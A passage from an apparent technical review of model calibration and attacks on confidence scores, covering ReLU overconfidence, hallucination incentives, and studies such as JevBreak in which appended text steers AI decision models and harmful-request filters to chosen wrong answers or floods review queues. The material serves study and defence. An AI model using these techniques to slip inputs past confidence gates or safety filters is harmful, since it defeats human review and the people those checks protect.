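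A rule with a low ECE can also be highly confident when it is wrong. Grabinski and colleagues define over-confidence as a rule's average confidence in its wrong answers. A rule that reports 98% confidence on every payment and is right 98% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its over-confidence is 0.98 because it also reports 98% on the payments it gets wrong.

They also warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. A model that is nearly always wrong, and less confident in its few right answers than in its wrong ones, can still have a fairly low ECE. Accuracy often falls that low under attack, so a low ECE offers little reassurance when a defender would most like to rely on it.

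### Why confidence rises far from the data

Large neural networks can have the same problem with strange inputs as the fraud rule, which is only a simple formula. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a very common type of network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, and ReLU networks combine these outputs in weighted sums.

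The proof starts with a fixed pattern of "on" (positive) and "off" units. The network then only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so each logit is an affine function of the input features, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Inputs that produce the same pattern form a region with flat sides. Because there are finitely many units, there are finitely many patterns and regions, so the whole network is piecewise affine. The fraud rule has no such units, so all its inputs lie in one region.

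Multiplying all the features of any input x by a growing number α moves the point αx along a ray from the origin, where every feature is 0. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that final region, the logit of class k is

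f_k(αx) = α × s_k + b_k

where s_k and b_k are fixed numbers for this ray. The class with the largest slope s_k eventually has the highest logit. Call it class m. Its softmax confidence is

1 / (1 + sum over other classes k of e^(b_k − b_m − α × (s_m − s_k)))

As α grows, every exponent in the sum heads towards minus infinity, so the sum shrinks to 0 and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose, for example, that two classes have logits of 2α + 1 and α + 3. At α = 1, the second class leads with 73% confidence. At α = 10, the logits are 21 and 13, and the first class leads with 99.97% confidence. The confidence rose because the input moved further out, without any new evidence about its class.

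The same thing happens to the payment from the twenty-year-old account. A payment of 750 dollars from a five-year-old account is a quarter of the way out on the same ray and has z = −4.5, or odds of 90 to 1 that it is legitimate. Multiplying both the amount and the age by four raises the odds to 3.3 million to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. If two classes did, the gap between their logits would stay the same however far an input moved within the region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, because an ordinarily trained network would hardly ever violate it. A network that violated it in every outer region would avoid the problem, but they knew of no way to train one.

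The result also holds only for "almost any" input. In the fraud rule, z is −1 everywhere on the ray where t = 2a, so confidence stays at about 73%. In any other direction, however close, confidence eventually approaches 100%.

### Why rescaling and rejection do not help

Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides every logit by a constant T chosen on held-out data. With T = 5, the payment's logit goes from z = −15 to −3, and confidence falls to 95.3%. But five times as far along the ray, z = −71 scales to −14.2, and confidence is above 99.9999%. For any fixed T, scaling slows the growth of the logits but doesn't stop it. A developer can therefore get a very low ECE on ordinary inputs and still have a rule that assigns almost 100% confidence to its decisions on inputs unlike any in its training data.

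A reject option, which lets the rule decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, also fails. For any threshold below 1, the rule's confidence is above it on inputs far enough from the training data, so the rule accepts them.

Some learned rules don't have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms of the form

e^(−γ × d²)

where d is the distance from the input to a stored training point and γ sets how quickly the term fades. Far from all the stored points, every term is close to 0, so all the logits are close to 0 and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

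r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough to bring every probability to between 49% and 51%. High confidence far from the data is therefore a property of certain formulas, not of learning in general.

### Images that look like noise

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so nobody can multiply an image by a million and still have a valid image. (Bank accounts don't live forever either.)

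Researchers already knew before the theorem that networks could give confident answers to meaningless images. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this when they gave random noise to a digit classifier. Hein and colleagues also cite *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in 2015 that networks made high-confidence predictions for images people could not recognise.

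Hein and colleagues tested whether their construction also worked with valid pixel values. They multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor α that made an ordinarily trained network 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. For each of their four ordinary networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but the effect evidently begins at distances that matter in practice.

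### Training for low confidence

An obvious remedy is to show the network meaningless images during training and penalise it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues did this by minimising

average over training images of −ln(confidence in the correct class) + average over noise images of ln(highest confidence in any class)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes, which means 10% each for ten classes. The noise consisted of random pixels and training images with their pixels shuffled, blurred to look less like static.

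In a stronger version, called adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), a gradient search first changes each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible. The network then learns from that worst case. Average confidence for the CIFAR-10 networks was as follows:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
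| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The new training did not raise the error rate on ordinary photographs, which was 8.87% with both ordinary training and training on plain noise, and 8.44% with ACET. But training on plain noise lowered confidence only on noise like that used in training, and a small search near that noise found inputs that brought confidence back up to 98.5%. ACET also kept confidence low on inputs found by such a search.

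Neither version helped with photographs of unfamiliar objects, which a deployed classifier is much more likely to receive than noise. The network learned to assign low confidence to noise, and it did the same for house numbers but not for photographs resembling its training data.

ACET also did not remove the problem the theorem describes. It raised the median α needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but some α was always enough. On house numbers, the ACET network still gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of the images after the researchers moved them back into the valid range.

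Outlier Exposure, from the same period, uses real images from other datasets instead of noise. It helps more with realistic images, but later tests showed that it still fails on inputs far from the training data.

### Changing the network itself

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem for ReLU networks. Rashid and colleagues made such a change. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class meaning "unfamiliar", with the logit

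w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the features that the network has computed by its last layer, and every weight w is positive. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow roughly in proportion to α, while the squares grow in proportion to α². If an ordinary logit is 10α and the extra one is α² − 50, the ordinary class wins easily at α = 1, by 10 to −49. At α = 20, the extra class wins by 350 to 200. The researchers proved that for almost any direction in a ReLU network, the extra class eventually has the highest probability.

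To compare the method with others, each detector's threshold was set so that it accepted 95% of ordinary test images, and the test counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. "Far-away noise" in the table means random noise multiplied by 10,000. The last column averages the results on six more realistic test sets. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Far-away noise accepted | More realistic unfamiliar images accepted |
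|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Model of typical internal features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The 20.0% is an average over five training runs with a standard error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce. An ordinary extra class therefore seems to work in some training runs and fail in others by chance, whereas the squared version works by construction.

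The proof covers only the far-away noise. PreLoad's 6.0% on realistic images comes from training the extra class on 300,000 other images, so it depends on how well those represent the images the network will be given. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, PreLoad still accepted 25.9% of unfamiliar images.

Another approach is to model which inputs are common and reject the rest, but this can fail too. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) report in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some of these models, which build up an image's probability piece by piece, give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than normal ones.

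Reducing confidence everywhere isn't a solution either. Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 networks trained to resist attacks with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. With either kind of training, two designs were much less confident than the rest: an ensemble of three networks and a network with normalised internal features. But they were too unsure of their correct answers and still fairly confident in wrong ones. Networks with improved activation functions or improved downsampling, the step that shrinks an image inside the network, did better, with high confidence mostly in correct answers.

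### Confidence in language models

The ReLU theorem doesn't explain why language models are overconfident. It relies on multiplying the input by a large number, which can't be done to a sentence, and most language models contain layers that rescale their internal signals to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues point out that one common type, layer normalisation, keeps the logits within bounds, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. It can still get very close. With two possible answers, a logit lead of 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

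*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) distinguishes the two main ways a language model can express confidence. Token confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "90% sure".

A token's probability depends on how the model might word its answer as well as on what the answer is. If asked for the largest planet, a model might give 50% to starting with "Jupiter" and 45% to starting with "The", as in "The largest planet is Jupiter". Both openings give the same answer, so the 50% would greatly understate the model's chance of being right. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the more general point that token probabilities are estimates about individual tokens, not about whether the whole answer is correct.

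Models trained only to predict text generally have well-calibrated probabilities for the next token, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Further training on example answers and human preferences makes their calibration considerably worse. One proposed reason is that the model learns to concentrate its probability on the kind of answer people prefer and neglects alternatives that might be correct.

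*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence scores that cluster near the top of the range regardless of how well the model performs. Models may have learned this from the way people express certainty.

These scores still contain some information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for Google's Gemma. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stated scores also reflect more than token probabilities, since the model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what those probabilities could explain.

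Researchers disagree about which kind of confidence is most reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* notes that some studies favour stated scores, others token probabilities, and others agreement among repeated answers. It finds that which kind looks better can depend on how it is measured, even when the answers are identical. A developer who chooses one based on a published comparison should therefore repeat the comparison on the intended task.

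Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *CALIBER* describes a method that rewards a model for correct answers and penalizes it by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on one type of question. Always stating 95% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36. Stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible value, so the model earns the most reward when its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

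In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors had low stated confidence after calibration training. This is an improvement for users, but like any measure of calibration, the result is an average over the test questions.

### Training that rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation of this kind lead models to keep producing plausible falsehoods, often called hallucinations. They recommend changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

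If a wrong answer loses m points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above m / (1 + m). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

Human preferences can also push models toward confident errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a model can earn a higher reward for making up an answer than for admitting ignorance.

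*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof doesn't establish how often errors occur or how confident the model must be when it makes them. The same paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Recent models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, defines the hallucination rate as

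incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, the rates were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate would mean about 24 wrong answers and a 4% rate one or two.

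A high hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows little. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model had both the highest accuracy, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Google's newer models guess far less, although the comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026.

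Some scoring has also moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and non-hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. One more correct answer would raise the index by 0.1 points, while one wrong answer would raise the hallucination rate from 0 to 2.5% and lower the index by 0.125 points. Guessing would raise the model's expected score only if it had at least a 56% chance of being right.

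The hallucination rate measures misplaced confidence only indirectly, because it records whether a model answered, not how much confidence it expressed. The rate is also an average over questions that Artificial Analysis chose, so a model with a 4% rate on those could guess much more often on another set, even if nobody tries to manipulate its confidence.

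## Attacks on confidence scores and on the thresholds that use them

Suppose the bank adds a confidence gate to its fraud rule. When the rule is at least 90% confident, the bank blocks or approves the payment automatically, and staff review the rest. The sigmoid reaches 90% at z = ln 9, about 2.2, so payments with z between −2.2 and 2.2 go to review.

A 3,000-dollar theft from a one-year-old account has z = 4, and the bank blocks it. If the thief asks for 2,000 dollars instead, z falls to 2. The rule still correctly labels the payment as fraud, but its confidence is now 88%, so the bank sends the payment to a person instead of blocking it. That person may be busy or easy to persuade.

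### Four aims

An attacker may want a confident wrong answer because it passes the threshold without anyone reviewing it. The model classifies the thief's 3,000-dollar payment from a nine-year-old account as legitimate with 98.2% confidence, so the payment passes without review.

Lowering a model's confidence in a correct answer can be just as useful to an attacker, as the 2,000-dollar theft shows. A saboteur could also lower the model's confidence that honest customers' payments are legitimate, so that those payments are held for review.

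Other attackers may want to make wrong answers score as high as right ones. No threshold can then separate the two, even though the rule makes no more mistakes than before.

Finally, an attacker can flood the review queue. A $1,000 payment from a one-year-old account has z = 0 and always goes to review. An attacker who submits a thousand of these payments can delay the review of a real theft, or tire the reviewers enough that one of them approves it.

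### Calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study attacks that distort a classifier's confidence but leave its answers alone. The attacker looks for an input x′ such that

f(x′) = f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An adversarial example in the narrow sense is subject to the same limit but changes the classifier's answer. Let k be that answer and p_k(x′) the probability the classifier assigns to it for the altered input x′. An underconfidence attack minimises the gap between p_k(x′) and the probability of the next most likely class, so the classifier comes close to giving a different answer. An overconfidence attack maximises p_k(x′).

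The researchers also combine these two attacks. Their maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. Their random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each input, between 1/K and 1, where K is the number of classes, and moves the model's confidence towards it.

In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the classifier's scores. A program changes a random square patch of the image and keeps the change if it moves the score in the direction the attacker wants without changing the predicted class. The program had up to 1,000 tries per image and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50 classifiers for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Their accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

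| Attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 42.7 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 1.0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 41.5 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 42.7 |

Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For photographs that started at about 90% confidence, the attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. For a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, the averages were 20 and 884. This favours attackers who want to create doubt or fill a review queue over those who want a confident wrong answer.

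### The worst possible calibration error

How bad can calibration get if the attacker can't change a single answer? Let q be the classifier's accuracy and K the number of classes. Among the wrong answers, accuracy is 0, so the largest possible gap comes from a confidence of 1. Among the right answers, accuracy is 1, and the attacker wants confidence as low as possible. It can't fall below 1/K, because the chosen answer has the highest of K probabilities that add up to 1. The largest gap there is 1 − 1/K. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives

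worst ECE = q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

For a classifier with 90% accuracy and ten classes, this limit is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91. With two classes, such as fraud and legitimate, it is 0.55. High accuracy therefore offers very little protection when there are many classes. For the ResNet-50 classifiers, the limit is 0.991. The attack reached 0.606, and Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of tries.

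ECE can also hide an attack. The vision transformer was underconfident on CIFAR-100, with 93.5% accuracy and 88.2% average confidence. The overconfidence attack raised its average confidence to 97.4% and lowered its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. An operator who monitored only ECE would have seen an improvement, although the attack raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

Software for spotting adversarial images often misses these attacks too. The detector SpectralDefense separated CIFAR-100 photographs from ordinary patch attacks perfectly, scoring 100 on a scale where guessing scores 50. It scored 70.5 against the underconfidence version and 52.3 against the overconfidence version. It did much better on traffic signs when the attacker used gradients, scoring 94.8 to 99.0.

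### Reversing the order of the scores

A bank that always reviews its least confident 10% of decisions needs wrong answers to tend to score lower than correct ones, but it doesn't need the scores to be calibrated probabilities. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attack the ordering of the scores directly in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*.

Their program changes every pixel in a single step, as in the fast gradient sign method, but targets the network's confidence instead of its loss. The step lowers confidence when the network's answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. If a step would change the answer, the program halves the step and tries again.

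After an attacker with full access to the image classifier EfficientNetB0 changed pixel values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost all of the network's 20% most confident answers were wrong. Its accuracy over all the photographs stayed at 77.67%. Raising the confidence threshold in response would have increased the error rate among accepted answers, since accepting every answer would give an error rate of only about 22%.

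An attacker without access to the network's internals can compute the steps on other networks and query the target only for its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this with a group of ten ResNet50 networks as the substitute. With the same limit of 0.005, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible threshold, rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for ResNet50 and from 6.9% to 18.5% for EfficientNetB0. The substitutes had the same architecture as the ResNet50 target, which probably explains much of the difference.

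Averaging the scores of several networks helped somewhat. For a group of five ResNet50 networks, the attack raised the average error rate from 6.4% to 18.2% when the attacker's substitutes had other designs, and to 27.9% when they had the same design.

This attack requires the attacker to know which answers are right, and that may be hard at scale. But some attackers don't care whether the answers are right. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise its model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

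### Attacks on deferral

A system that learns when to hand a case over is not necessarily safer than one that applies a fixed threshold. SelectiveNet, for example, has a separate output, trained alongside the classifier, that decides whether to accept the classifier's answer. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a version that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and accepted about 65% of them. Attacking the class scores raised the error rate among accepted answers from 0.12% to 7.96%, while attacking the accept-or-reject output raised it to 7.47%.

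If a system can defer to experts, an attacker may care more about who decides than about what the model answers. Suppose a bank's system estimates that its model has a 5% chance of being wrong about a payment and a specialist has a 1% chance. The system adds 3 percentage points to the specialist's figure for the cost of their time, and because the total of 4% is still below 5%, it sends the payment to the specialist. An attacker who can lower the model's estimated error to 3% can make the system leave the decision to the model, even though the model's answer and its real chance of being wrong haven't changed.

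The same attacker could also get simple payments sent to the specialists until they have no time left. If there are several experts, the attacker could steer a case to the one who knows least about it. A defender who tests only the accuracy of the model and the experts will miss these attacks, because the weakness is in the rule that assigns the cases.

### Attacks on confidence stated in words

Attackers can also manipulate the confidence a language model states in its answers, such as "90% sure". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower these scores by making small changes to questions about general knowledge, medicine and multi-step reasoning. Their programs replaced words with synonyms, introduced typing errors, or swapped and removed words, and kept the changes that lowered the stated confidence.

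In tests of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo with four ways of asking for confidence, random synonym substitutions, swaps and removals lowered the models' stated confidence on 42.5% of the questions. The average drop was 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions.

Confidence scores were much less stable when the user asked for more detail. When GPT-3.5-turbo gave just an answer and a score for questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its average confidence fell from 94.1% to 93.4%. When it had to state its confidence in each step of its reasoning, the average fell from 68.8% to 58.7%.

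These attacks often changed the answers too. On average, the random edits changed 42.0% of the originally correct answers and 74.0% of the originally incorrect ones. An image classifier's confidence and answer come from the same probabilities, so an attacker can lower the confidence down to a known point without changing the answer. A language model's stated confidence is not tied to its answer in this fixed way.

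Some of the drop in confidence may be reasonable, because removing a word can make a question unclear. One of the four methods averages several random answers, so keeping the lowest score from many attempts would find some drops by chance alone. Both models are several generations old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models. Obadinma and Zhu report that common defences mostly failed or made things worse.

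### Decision models

In 2026, several companies released decision models, which are built for confidence gates. A decision model receives evidence, a question and a fixed list of answers. It returns one answer and a probability for every option. It can't write free text or refuse. The best-known example is JEV, from TypeSafe AI, and OpenAI offers a similar service, the Decisions API. Businesses can use these models to send complaints to the right team, rank software flaws or filter messages before a chatbot sees them.

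The fixed menu guarantees that other software can read the answer, but the evidence may not have determined that answer. The evidence often comes from someone with an interest in the result, such as the customer who wrote the complaint.

Operators also need to check which number their gate uses. For a question with n options, JEV reports both the probabilities and a separate confidence value:

(n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1)

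where p_max is the highest probability. The result is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. With two options, a probability of 0.85 becomes a confidence of 0.70. With five options it becomes 0.81. A threshold of 0.85 on the probability is therefore less strict than a threshold of 0.85 on this confidence value.

### How often an attacker can choose the answer

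*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven decision models on 240 records from 16 tasks, including legal clauses, company filings and software changes. The attacker could only add text to one field of the evidence and could not change the original evidence, the question or the menu of answers. The researchers targeted each wrong answer for each record separately, which gave 990 targets per model. They counted only the records that a model answered correctly without an attack.

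The attack program added text, read the probabilities the model returned and revised the text, using at most 256 queries per target. Depending on the model, it obtained the chosen wrong answer for 32% to 99% of targets and needed a median of 17 to 72 queries per success.

In one record, seven models had to decide whether a password-like string in published code was a real credential. It was, but 15 to 18 queries per model were enough to make all seven answer "placeholder or test". JEV 1.13 gave that wrong answer a probability of 0.84, and JEV 1.14 gave it 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 would have sent both decisions to a reviewer, but a threshold of 0.80 would have let both through.

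Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model resisted attack. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and Cloudflare's clef were both about 95% accurate without an attack, but the attack succeeded on 88.2% of targets for gpt-6-luna and 69.1% for clef. On 77.2% of the records that gpt-6-luna answered correctly, the attacker could make it choose any of the wrong options. For JEV 1.14 the figure was 20.2%, and most of those records had only two or three options.

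Attack success also depended on the type of question. When the text itself settled the answer, as in deciding what a complaint was about, attacks on the two JEV versions succeeded for only 3% to 9% of targets. But when models had to pick which file a software fix had changed, attacks on all seven succeeded for 83% to 100% of targets. Added text that names a plausible file doesn't contradict a bug report, so the report provides less evidence against it.

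Birur and colleagues' attacks on gpt-6-luna succeeded more often with the fixed menu (88.2%) than through OpenAI's ordinary chat interface (76.5%). The chat rate fell to 59.9% when the model reasoned at length before answering. The two interfaces differ in several ways, including their instructions and how they report probabilities, so it's unclear why attacks succeeded more often with the menu.

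The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, and have a commercial interest in showing that these models need testing, but they also reported results that favour the models, such as JEV's resistance on long menus. The sample of just 15 records per task is a more basic limit. The percentages describe these records and this attack, and a business with different questions could see very different results.

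### A threshold of 0.85

The researchers then measured how well a gate would have worked. They took the decisions that each model originally gave a probability of at least 0.85 and counted how many the attacker could turn into a chosen wrong answer that also reached 0.85.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Targeted success | Confident decisions turned into confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
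| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | Between 0.3% and 4.9% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | Between 0.3% and 4.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | Between 0.3% and 4.9% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | Between 0.3% and 4.9% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | About one in five |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | About one in five |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | Nearly nine in ten |

Birur and colleagues' figures show that the threshold worked on four models and failed on three, although they write that it failed on two. The worst failure was on GLiNER2.5, a small classifier whose typical wrong answer under attack had a probability of 0.99. On the four models where the threshold worked, the typical wrong answer had a probability between 0.61 and 0.75.

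A model can be easy to mislead and still suit a confidence gate, as clef shows. The attacker got clef to give the chosen answer for more than two thirds of targets, but rarely with enough confidence to avoid review. With gpt-6-luna, high confidence before the attack offered almost no protection. When the researchers sorted its decisions into four groups by how far the right answer had led the others, the attack succeeded on between 84% and 92% of targets in each group. For JEV, success fell from 62% in the group with the smallest lead to 21% in the group with the largest.

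Even the good results may be too optimistic. The program stopped as soon as the model returned the target answer, whereas an attacker who knew about the gate would go on trying to raise that answer's probability. The low figures for JEV, strands-2B and clef show that this search rarely produced confident wrong answers, but they don't show that such answers are hard to produce on purpose.

The probabilities also help the attacker search. When the target answer started below 0.01 and another answer was at 0.99 or above, the probabilities initially gave the program little guidance, and success on JEV 1.13 was 26% instead of 62%. On gpt-6-luna, it was about 88% either way. Limiting the probabilities a service returns might slow some attacks, but these figures don't prove it, because the most confident decisions may also be the hardest to change.

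### Filling the review queue

An attack that misses its target can still lower confidence enough that the case would go to a reviewer. Among decisions that started with a confidence of 0.85 or above, failed attacks pushed 66% to 91% of the correct answers below that threshold, depending on the model.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviews 500 of them. Attackers submit another 1,000 records a day with added text, and 80% end up below the threshold. The queue grows to 1,300 a day, so staff who can handle 500 fall behind by 800 every day. No single threshold solves both problems, because raising it stops more of the confident wrong answers but sends even more cases to the queue, and lowering it does the opposite.

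However, the attacker may have to tailor the text to each record. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tried to fill a review queue by adding one fixed sentence to harmless requests. The sentence raised the share held back by three GLM language models from 9–12% to 19–31%, but it had no clear effect on JEV or two GPT models. Even without an attack, though, JEV held back 27% of the harmless requests, which would already have given its reviewers many to check.

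### What changed between two versions

A new version of a model can remove some failures and introduce others. Without an attack, versions 1.13 and 1.14 of JEV both gave the right answer for 981 targets. The attack succeeded on both versions for 251 of these targets, only on version 1.13 for 107, only on version 1.14 for 57, and on neither for 566.

The newer version has fewer failures overall, 308 instead of 358. But a company that tested version 1.13 and then upgraded would not know about the 57 new failures, many of which came from one task, assigning companies to industries. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, because the researchers searched each version separately with randomly generated text. Running the search twice on the same version would show how many.

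Using several models at once gives only partial protection. Without an attack, all seven models gave the right answer on 641 targets. The attacker could mislead all seven on 72 of these targets and at least one on each of the others. However, the attacker needed a separate text for each model, so this doesn't show that a single text would fool a vote among them.

### A test that found no confident escapes

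Li and colleagues looked for confident failures in JEV 1.13 and found almost none. They used it as a filter in front of a chatbot, with the options to pass a message, send it to review or block it. Before any attack text was added, JEV stopped 79 of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then added their most effective text to each request and checked whether JEV's confidence in its rating of the harm's severity was still at least 0.7.

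The added text weakened the verdict on 19 of the 79 requests. Twelve went from block to review and seven from block to pass. Only one of the 19 kept a confidence of at least 0.7, and it went to review. The seven that passed all had confidence below 0.7, so a gate at that threshold would have sent them to a person.

The sample is too small for this result to be very reassuring, since finding no confident escapes among 79 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The result also agrees quite well with Birur and colleagues, who found that at most 4.9% of JEV's confident decisions became confident wrong answers. The two studies disagree much more about how often an attack works at all. Li and colleagues got 9% of the stopped requests through, while the search in *JevBreak* succeeded on 36.6% of its targets for the same version. The tasks differed, and Li and colleagues used a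 fixed text, while the search in *JevBreak* revised its text for each target.

The confidence test also covered only one task, filtering harmful requests. In the same study, JEV had to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones, which requires weighing the sender, the links and the tone together. Without an attack, it caught 62 of 100 phishing emails. Three versions of added text got 19%, 24% and 29% of those 62 through, although similar text got no harmful requests past the filter. Li and colleagues didn't test whether JEV was confident about the emails it let through, so a gate that works for harmful requests might not work for phishing.

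### Recalibration and retraining

The usual ways of improving calibration do little against an attacker. Obadinma and colleagues applied their maximum miscalibration attack to ResNet-50 classifiers with different defences on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on ordinary adversarial examples | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
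| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling gave the best calibration before the attack and the worst after it. The researchers also designed a defense that trains the model on calibration attacks. It helped less than training on ordinary adversarial examples, but it reduced accuracy less.

Compression scaling, their other proposal, assumes that a good classifier is usually right and that low scores are probably the attacker's work, so it moves low scores into a high range. This brings average confidence back towards accuracy but keeps the scores in the same order. If the attack has put wrong answers above right ones, they stay there. A bank that reviews its lowest-scoring payments will then still review the wrong payments, and the low ECE would not reveal the problem.

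### Certified calibration

A certificate puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can do, whichever attack they use. One way to get it is to average a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes slowly as the input changes, so we can calculate the range the confidence must stay in while the input stays within a set distance of the original. Obadinma and colleagues found that the guaranteed minimum confidence was much the same for attacked images as for the originals. But they considered the method too slow, and thought it reduced accuracy too much, to make other defences unnecessary.

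They also cite 2023 work by Emde and colleagues on certified calibration, which limits the calibration error over a whole set of inputs. A simple limit of this kind follows from the definition of ECE. If each answer is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, ECE cannot exceed the average distance between these scores and the confidence values, because averaging within bins can cancel errors but not increase them.

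Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right. Certificates guarantee that the attacker can't change any answer, can't push confidence in the right answers below 0.70, and can't push confidence in the wrong ones above 0.95. Then

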